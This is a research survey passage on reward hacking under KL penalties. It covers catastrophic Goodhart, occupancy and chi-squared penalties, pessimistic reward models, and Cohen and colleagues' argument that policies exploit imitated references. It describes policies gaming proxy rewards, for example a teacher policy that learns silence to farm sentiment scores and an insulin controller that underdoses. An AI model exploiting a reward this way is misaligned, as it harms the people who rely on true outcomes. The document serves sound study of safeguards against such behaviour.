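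Two of the quality measures used to evaluate GARDO are the same reward models that select images for the penalty, so some of the evidence for the method is less independent than it looks. The comparison with HPSv3 avoids this problem. The method also depends on those auxiliary models having different faults from the proxy. If the proxy and both auxiliary models overrate the same kind of image, their rankings agree and the exploit goes unpenalised. He et al. name the need for auxiliary models as the main limitation and leave open whether the method would scale to video.

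## When a policy close to its reference still exploits the reward

A policy can stay very close to its reference in KL divergence and still exploit the reward, because the KL divergence doesn't measure how much proxy reward a change of policy brings or which situations it leads to. A few responses may have errors in their proxy reward so large that producing them slightly more often is enough to exploit it. Slightly different actions, repeated over many steps, may also lead to situations the reference policy almost never reaches.

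### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. In its analysis, the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how fast the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. The distribution of a variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) × P(X > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws such as 1/t² are heavy-tailed.

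Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t from 1 upwards. Its average is then 2, and one response in a million scores above 1,000. Now raise the probability of scoring above 1,000 to 0.005, without changing the relative probabilities of the responses on either side of that line. Responses above the line average 2,000, so the average proxy reward rises from 2 to about 12. The divergence is

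KL = 0.005 × ln(0.005/0.000001) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.999999) = 0.043 − 0.005 = 0.038 nats

With a standard normal reward, the same divergence could raise the average by at most √(2 × 0.038), or about 0.28.

Rarer exploits require even less divergence from the reference. Raising the probability of a score above one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.000005 also adds about 10 to the average, with a divergence of only 0.00007 nats. Theorem 1 generalises the example to any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, showing that some distribution has an average as high as one likes and a divergence as small as one likes. The proof raises the probability of exceeding t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average and produces a divergence of at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. Under an exponential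 tail, where P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm equals t and the divergence stays near c nats.

By Theorem 2, if the reward is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain in average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result from distributions of reward to policies, assuming that the outcome of each action is deterministic and that the return depends only on the final state. Both assumptions hold for a language model that adds one token at a time and gets a score for the finished text. Such a model can assign any probabilities to complete texts, so it can carry out the reweighting in Theorem 1 with the same divergence.

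None of these three theorems requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Together they imply that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no divergence from the reference policy and almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

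The name overstates the result, which establishes only a lack of improvement in true reward. In the example, 99.5 per cent of responses come from the same distribution as before, so little is lost if the rest are just useless. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy that matched the reference in true reward would not count as reward hacking. A large loss at a tiny divergence requires harms that are themselves heavy-tailed (Theorem 1 applied to the true reward with its sign reversed) and a proxy that scores those harmful responses highly.

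Theorem 4 gives the favourable case, and it does need independence. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. The KL-regularised optimum shows why, because its factor exp(proxy reward/β) equals exp(error/β) × exp(true reward/β). Under independence, the error's part has no effect on the distribution of true reward, so the policy improves as if it had trained on the true reward alone. (Strictly, the tails must be lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are. With an exponential tail, the optimum stops existing once β is small enough.)

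Light-tailed error can still be exploited if it is not independent of the true reward. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A response can score above 6 with a true reward above 6, which happens about once in a billion responses, or with a true reward near 1 and an error of about 5, which is far more common. Nearly all the highest-scoring responses are therefore mediocre, even though the error averages zero at every level of true reward.

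### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic reference policy than Llama.

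Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, about as much as picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers would. That policy would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. However, Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation, which light-tailed errors would not cause if they were independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true reward, as in the example above.

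They also doubt that ordinary training with a KL penalty would lead to catastrophic Goodhart, even with heavy tails. Policies with near-zero divergence are only one family of high-scoring policies, and they expect training to increase reward and divergence together, so true reward can also rise. They think the danger is greater when developers adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. A policy at the target can still gain proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. It must then reduce divergence elsewhere, and it loses less proxy reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers than by exploiting less often.

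A bounded reward, such as a check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, rules out this problem. But clipping an unbounded reward can introduce a new error. If a trading agent's profits are clipped, for example, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

### Small changes in action, large changes in situation

A policy that acts many times can drift away from its reference even when no single reward is extreme. Suppose an insulin controller gives slightly too much or slightly too little in each period, which moves the patient's glucose one unit down or up. The reference policy does each half the time. The trained policy gives too little 60 per cent of the time, because its proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. The divergence at each decision is

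0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02 nats

After 400 periods, the reference policy leaves glucose unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 20 units. The trained policy raises it by 80 units, or four standard deviations, but a penalty on the average divergence per decision measures only 0.02 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a realistic simulator of type 1 diabetes. A policy that chose doses close to the reference policy's gave slightly less insulin and took typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that penalising the divergence between action probabilities cannot guarantee safety in general. For any standard measure of divergence, and however steeply the penalty rises with it, there is an environment with a correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward.

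They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. The distinction matters for a language model that holds long conversations or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. It doesn't matter for a model that writes one answer and stops, since it gets the same prompts whatever it does.

Comparing occupancy measures does not by itself deal with heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that the KL divergence has the same weakness there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also change the measure of divergence, from KL to chi-squared:

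χ²(trained ‖ reference) = the sum over all pairs of (μ_trained − μ_reference)² / μ_reference

Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of how often the trained policy and the reference policy visit a state-action pair, while KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio. For example, raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.005 gives a KL divergence of 0.038 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 25.

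### A lower bound on true reward

The use of chi-squared comes from a theorem. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each change in return in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

change in true return ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy return − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The correlation must be positive, and the trained policy may visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy sometimes visits. Both standard deviations must also be finite.

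The proof relies on splitting the standardised proxy reward into r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder, which has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the change in proxy return, and the rest must come from true reward.

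For example, if r = 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy return by one standard deviation with a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true return must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

The same inequality implies that a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain when the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. If P(X > t) = 1/t³, the variance is finite, and raising the probability of exceeding t to 5/t gives a divergence of about 25t, which grows as the exploit becomes more extreme. If P(X > t) = 1/t², the variance is infinite, and the divergence stays at about 25 however extreme the exploit is. With still heavier tails, the divergence shrinks towards zero, and chi-squared fails to limit the gain, just as KL does.

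### Results with occupancy penalties

Computing the chi-squared divergence directly is impractical in large environments. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and subtract a penalty based on that ratio from each reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The occupancy columns compare both states and actions.

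| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as for actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

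The glucose task gives the clearest support for occupancy measures. Penalising actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference policy, whereas penalising occupancy recovered most of the improvement available from the true reward. In the traffic task, the action penalty worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalty. In the pandemic task, every penalised policy remained far below the one trained on the true reward. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is smaller. In RLHF it was 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

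These results also use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers chose by comparing true rewards. A designer who lacks the true reward can't choose the weight this way, although in their tests the occupancy and chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the penalties on actions.

### When the correlation is unknown

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the best policy under this objective is at least as good as the reference by the true reward. This λ would need no tuning if r were known, but a designer doesn't know r.

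If the designer knows nothing about r, choosing the most cautious value leaves them with the reference policy. As r approaches zero, λ approaches the standard deviation of the proxy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy's proxy gain can then exceed the penalty, so the objective never favours leaving the reference.

After training, developers can measure the proxy gain in standard deviations and divide it by √χ² to get a ratio q. The bound guarantees an improvement whenever r is above √(1 − q²). A ratio of 0.9 requires a correlation above 0.44, and a ratio of 0.5 requires one above 0.87. Before training, developers could estimate r by collecting careful judgements of the reference policy's behaviour. But a modest sample will usually miss a one-in-a-million event, and if the error in that event is large enough, the true correlation can be considerably lower than the estimate.

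Even knowing r exactly wouldn't guarantee progress. For every value of r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy gets a positive bound. They also construct problems in which maximising the bound yields the best policy. The theorem can certify an improvement once training has found one, but it doesn't guarantee that a certifiable improvement exists.

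### Making the reward model pessimistic

Limiting distance from the reference makes sense if the proxy can't be trusted far from it. A designer can instead try to make the proxy trustworthy there, or at least make its errors harmless. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, they sample 64 answers and take the highest-scoring one. They then adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to those of the reference policy's answers, while still requiring the model to predict people's recorded choices, so an answer can keep a high score only if those choices support it.

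They tested the method with one-billion-parameter models that summarised Reddit posts. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person, and it rated the starting model's summary better in 25.6 per cent of comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (per cent) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
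| Pessimistic | no | 40.8 | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |

The policy at 114 nats shows that a large divergence doesn't always mean reward hacking. It doesn't show much benefit from allowing that divergence, since an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well at 9.2 nats. The evidence for a benefit is stronger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the training data also scored the results, so its score was the true reward. The pessimistic method reached 98.3 per cent, compared with 91.8 for ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

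Xu and colleagues also prove that, if the reward model can represent the true reward, their method does nearly as well as any policy that picks the best of n samples and is covered by the preference data. With n = 64, such policies are only about 3 nats from the model that supplies the samples. The policy at 114 nats came from reinforcement learning instead, so the evidence for its safety is experimental.

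### Repairing the reward when the reference is poor

A penalty on distance also keeps the trained policy near bad behaviour when the reference policy is bad. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and ask for preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's. They use the answers to update the correction, which changes the reward for the next round. They use the reference policy only for these comparisons.

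Raising the score of the better behaviour or lowering that of the worse one can fix a wrong ranking. The method assumes that most exploits come from rewards that are too generous, so it favours lowering scores. It also discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with the stated preferences. Both pressures fade over time so that the correction can still fix proxies that are too harsh.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and on a small tomato-watering game. In every task, the final policies beat the reference policy and matched or beat all the alternatives, including the occupancy penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. In a further test, the method matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised network. The main comparison averaged only three runs, and on traffic the method's lead over every alternative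 was not statistically significant in any round.

A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences in these experiments. One trial added noise to them, but the experiments did not otherwise test the cost or inconsistency of real human judgement. Repairing the reward also did not end the exploitation permanently, since performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained longer against the repaired glucose reward. They prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference, but the proof assumes noiseless preferences of a kind that the experiments did not use.

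### Screening what the agent learns from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead control which experiences the agent learns from. When a step gives the agent a surprising reward, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. In one game, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 extra points for actions that push the box down. Because the agent's estimate already assigns value to upward movement, the program rejects the experience of pressing that cell.

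If the estimate is within ε of the true return for both copies, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with discarding it. This limit applies to each decision, so small losses could still add up over many decisions. Over ten runs on each of four small games and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

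Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether an occupancy penalty could have achieved the same result in the four games. They compared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploits the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. A penalty weight is useful only if the true-reward policy has the highest penalised return. Suppose the three policies have proxy returns of 10, 30 and 14, respectively, and the exploiting and true-reward policies lie at distances 4 and 2 from the reference. The weight must be below (14 − 10)/2 = 2 for the true-reward policy to beat the reference, but above (30 − 14)/(4 − 2) = 8 for it to beat the exploiting policy, so no weight meets both conditions.

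With one method of turning the learned values into policies, some weight worked in every run of one game, but no weight worked in any run of the other three. With a second method, which gave more decisive policies, a suitable chi-squared weight existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 per cent of runs across the four games. KL did no better overall, with a suitable weight in 40, 50, 0 and 0 per cent of runs.

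These figures don't contradict the lower bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, which guarantees a policy no worse than the reference but doesn't guarantee reaching the best one. The test is also narrow because it ranks three finished policies, and training with the penalty might have found a fourth that was safe and nearly as good. In their version of the tomato game, Laidlaw and colleagues reached a true reward of 9.17 with a chi-squared occupancy penalty, compared with 5.86 for the reference and 8.54 for training on the true reward. In the version used by Opryshko and colleagues, a suitable weight existed in at most 30 per cent of runs. Whether a penalty can work depends on how far the best policy is from the chosen reference and how much reward the exploit earns.

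Screening doesn't need a reference policy, but it needs initial data free of exploits. Without such data, the agent in the box game exploited the reward as readily as an unprotected one. In five of the seven tasks, freezing a reward model trained on the clean data worked as well as using the true reward, so much of the benefit came from the data. In the tomato game, the researchers also had to supply a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered. The method fails when the agent's estimate already assigns value to the exploit. In the boat race, bonus items give reward from the start, so an agent that had learned to value them would accept the experience of circling to collect more.

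## Why an imitated reference policy allows behaviour its source would never show

Designers who penalise distance from a reference policy take that policy as given. For a language model, the reference is usually a network trained to predict what people write. The designers trust the people but can't use them as the reference, because nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that a reward-maximising policy can exploit differences between the imitator and the people it imitates, and that more training data barely helps.

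### Four premises

Their argument rests on four premises:

1. A careful imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because in a new situation its data don't rule them out.
2. A policy trained to maximise reward can amplify that probability.
3. Policies that come close to the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, above all in new situations.

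A "careful" imitator here means a Bayesian one, which keeps many hypotheses about how the person behaves, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards those that predict the person's actions well. Suppose it has the records of a clerk who has checked invoices for ten years, and an invoice arrives in a currency that appears nowhere in the records. The hypothesis that the clerk checks every invoice fits the records perfectly, but so does the hypothesis that the clerk approves invoices in unfamiliar currencies unread and checks all others. The second hypothesis has less weight only because the exception makes it slightly longer.

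An imitator of the clerk that only sampled from its own predictions would rarely approve an invoice unread. Training that rewards the number of invoices processed would make this more likely, and the KL penalty for that change depends on how uncertain the imitator is about what the clerk would do rather than on what the clerk actually does.

The simplicity premise concerns the length of a description, not the computation needed to carry it out. A program that searches every possible plan and picks the highest-scoring one is short, although running it could take longer than the age of the universe.

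### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other. Cohen and colleagues show this with Bernoulli distributions, which describe a choice between two outcomes. To put numbers on the idea, suppose the clerk approves an invoice unread with probability 0, the imitator with probability 0.01 and the trained policy with probability 0.02. Then

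KL(clerk ‖ imitator) = 1 × ln(1/0.99) = 0.010 nats

KL(trained ‖ imitator) = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.004 nats

KL(trained ‖ clerk) = infinite

Even if the trained policy approved half of all invoices unread, its divergence from the imitator would be only 1.6 nats.

The way developers train imitators makes such gaps likely. Maximising the probability of a person's recorded actions amounts to minimising KL(person ‖ imitator). In this order, the divergence heavily penalises giving too little probability to what the person does, but only lightly penalises giving a little to what the person never does. That small probability then keeps the KL penalty low for a policy that takes the action.

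Limiting total variation distance works even worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely than under the reference, even when the reference imitates the person perfectly. With a limit of 0.1, a policy can move a tenth of its probability to the highest-scoring outcome, including one that the reference never produces. A finite KL divergence at least excludes outcomes to which the reference gives zero probability.

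### Theorem 1

The theorem makes the argument exact for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. The predictor's hypotheses are all possible programs, and a program of l bits starts with weight 2⁻ˡ. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, U is the function that scores a whole history (the proxy reward), and h is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. An event E is unprecedented if it has not happened before.

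After any unprecedented event E, and for any target v below the highest expected score then available, some policy scores more than v and satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitator) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h)] × ln 2 nats

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead. With natural logarithms that gives a looser limit, which also holds, but the proof supports the tighter one.)

K(U) is the number of bits needed to specify what the policy maximises, and K(E) is the number needed to specify the event that sets it off. K(v × h) is the number needed to specify the target score v multiplied by h. The proof uses this product because a program can approximate the expected score from below only in that form. A tiny h need not add many bits, because a short program can specify a number like 2^(−1,000,000) by its exponent. The constant d accounts for the code that joins these pieces, and is the same for every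 scoring function and event.

The proof takes any program that models the person and builds a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then acts to get a high score on U. The variant is at most n bits longer, where n is the sum in the square brackets, so it starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. Since every program has such a variant, the variants together hold at least 2⁻ⁿ of the total weight when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the score-maximising policy gives it, so the divergence can't exceed n × ln 2.

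If n were 30, the variants would hold about a billionth of the weight, and the score-maximising policy would diverge from the imitator by at most 20.8 nats in total, whether it acted for ten steps or a million. A budget of 25 nats would then hardly constrain the policy. That freedom can do harm with the rewards Cohen and colleagues have in mind, for which very high scores are a bad sign, but it would be welcome with an accurate reward.

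More data makes some unprecedented events familiar, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple unprecedented events never run out. The complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step 10¹² is an example, since it happens only once and takes few symbols to describe. A policy can also wait for such an event without using any of its KL budget, because KL divergence adds up over time and exact imitation adds nothing. However, the simplest event still to come may occur long after people stop using the agent, so the result doesn't show how soon such an opportunity will arise.

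### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. In a simulated conversation, the trained policy wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral's base model, which was also the reference policy, wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this score was the policy's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

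The researchers had trouble with the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the policy never started learning, or it found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered. They therefore built a budget for divergence from Mixtral into the network. At each token, the network set the share of the remaining budget to use, and a program blended the network's probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that share. The budget for a whole conversation was 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy collected much less reward than the others.

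With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many fit into one conversation. In an invented example, six ordinary exchanges of 40 tokens, each scoring 0.9, would earn 5.4, whereas thirty-two empty exchanges of 8 tokens would earn 16. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. Ten nats were too few for the policy to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used almost all of them to move towards silence, with moderate success.

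Much of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Similarly, the policy in the proof of Theorem 1 incurs divergence once, when it switches to simple behaviour, and very little afterwards.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side, in per cent, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points:

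| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against base model | 11.3 to 88.7 | 4.0 to 96.0 |
| 10-nat policy against base model | 15.3 to 84.7 | 29.0 to 71.0 |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7 to 82.3 | 14.3 to 85.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge, and its preferences are a poor substitute for a measured true reward. The central finding doesn't depend on those preferences, though, because the silence is plain in the transcripts and few people would call it good teaching.

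A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that its reference does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral while moving more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. Their doubt is a guess about the training data, and nobody has counted how often such conversations occur in it.

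The experiment did not test the premise that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but being optimal is not what makes it simple. For example, if the reward were for winning chess games, a good policy would have a short description only in the sense of "search for the winning move", and the experiment includes no such case.

### Total and per-token divergence

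The researchers also retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so the tighter limit per token did not make the behaviour more ordinary. A policy needs to switch to silence only once, and in a longer conversation it then stays silent for longer.

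A per-token limit doesn't show how much total divergence is available for the switch. Budgets of 20 nats over 512 tokens and 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.04 nats per token, but the first leaves twice as much for the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence. The insulin controller described earlier also supports this advice, since its 0.02 nats per decision add up to 8 nats over 400 decisions. Even a small total does not prove that a policy is safe, as the silent teacher shows.

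### How far the theorem reaches

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They answer that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a fault there is a reason to worry about systems that become more careful and open-minded. That gives some reason to doubt that better imitation will solve the problem by itself. But the proof needs hypotheses with unlimited computing time, such as "from now on the person maximises U", and a neural network, which has a fixed amount of computation per token, can represent only crude versions of that hypothesis. The theorem is better read as a limit that imitation may approach than as a forecast for any present model. The experiment used only one model of moderate strength, so it doesn't show whether stronger imitators are easier or harder to exploit.

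The danger also requires an optimiser. In the example with n = 30, sampling from the imitator would produce the score-maximising behaviour about once in a billion times. This fits with *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers. The paper rejects several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, including the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument".

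### Reference policies that are too certain

Work on robots has found the opposite fault in reference policies that neural networks learn from a small number of expert demonstrations. For each state, such a network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the variance shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown because the network had no data on what the expert would do.

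For normal distributions with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀, where the subscript marks the reference,

KL(trained ‖ reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½

If the means of the trained and reference policies differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. Shrinking only the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, to 0.01 raises it to about 1,297 nats. The gradient also grows, in proportion to 1/σ₀², and the penalty pulls the trained policy towards actions that are little better than guesses. When Rudner and colleagues held a reference policy's mean actions fixed and reduced its variance, the penalty and the gradients exploded and the returns fell.

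They fixed the fault with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In one task, a simulated five-fingered hand had to open a door after 25 demonstrations. The reference policies they compared had identical mean actions, which alone opened the door about 80 per cent of the time, and differed only in how they computed variance. Policies trained with neural-network variances succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and later got worse, while the policy trained with the Gaussian process reached nearly 100 per cent. Combining several networks into an ensemble didn't fix the problem, and neither did the minimum variance that all the neural-network versions already had. The Gaussian process made each training epoch about 70 per cent slower on the door task with 5,000 data points.

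Making the imitator better calibrated can't fix both faults. A reference whose predictions reflect its uncertainty in unfamiliar states leaves the policy free to explore there. This helped with the door because the reward, 1 for an open door, was accurate, but with a flawed proxy the same freedom is the danger described in Theorem 1. Cohen and colleagues propose giving the policy the option not to act when the imitator is uncertain.

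### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator also keeps weighted hypotheses about the person, but it doesn't average them. It ranks them by weight and keeps the hypothesis in place n if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses about the clerk remain:

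| | Check the invoice | Pass it to a colleague | Approve it unread | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.60 | 0.395 | 0.005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

As long as the true description of the person is among the remaining hypotheses, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the true one. Every ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference's is then at least as large as it would be with the person as reference, so

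KL(trained ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(trained ‖ person)

Any KL budget measured from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. If the person would never do something, a policy with finite KL divergence from the imitator will never do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

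The true description stays among the remaining hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. With w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, that is 99.9 per cent. Asking also becomes rarer over time: the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over an unlimited future, is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem, in which it stands in for a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. Each client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their taste. With about half a million hypotheses, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 called for a recommendation, and no client left in any of 20 runs. With equal starting weights and the α they used, 10⁻¹⁴, the formula gives a limit of about 10⁵⁰,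 far above the number of requests observed.

The guarantees hold only if the set of hypotheses contains an exact description of the person, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic, and if α is well below a starting weight that nobody knows. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a language model either, or even a faithful approximation, so Cohen and colleagues report no experiment with it. An ensemble of models could replace the list of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every serious possibility. The robot results support their caution, because networks that are all overconfident in the same unfamiliar state may agree and never trigger a request for help.

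### Work since then

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a method that comes close to the pessimistic rule and that developers can run. It uses k models, s of which are assumed to be safe. The program draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts it abstains. If three models give a response probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and s is 2, the program accepts it with probability 0.25/0.3, or 83 per cent. It never accepts a response to which two of the three models give zero probability. With s = 1 and a single attempt, the chance of producing a given response is exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, except that the program abstains where the imitator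 would ask a question. The method fails if all the models share a fault. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes consensus sampling's control of risk as only partial, and adds a step that identifies and excludes models that look unsafe for a given task.

Other work has extended the idea of asking for help to agents that pursue a reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent that can consult a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states does nearly as well as it should, even where some mistakes are permanent. Its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) comes closest to reversing Theorem 1, in which a policy could depart from its reference once a simple unprecedented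 event occurred. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs* instead hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down, as soon as a simply described catastrophic event first occurs. The safety guarantees assume that mentors never cause such an event, and a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop a successor that the agent has already built.

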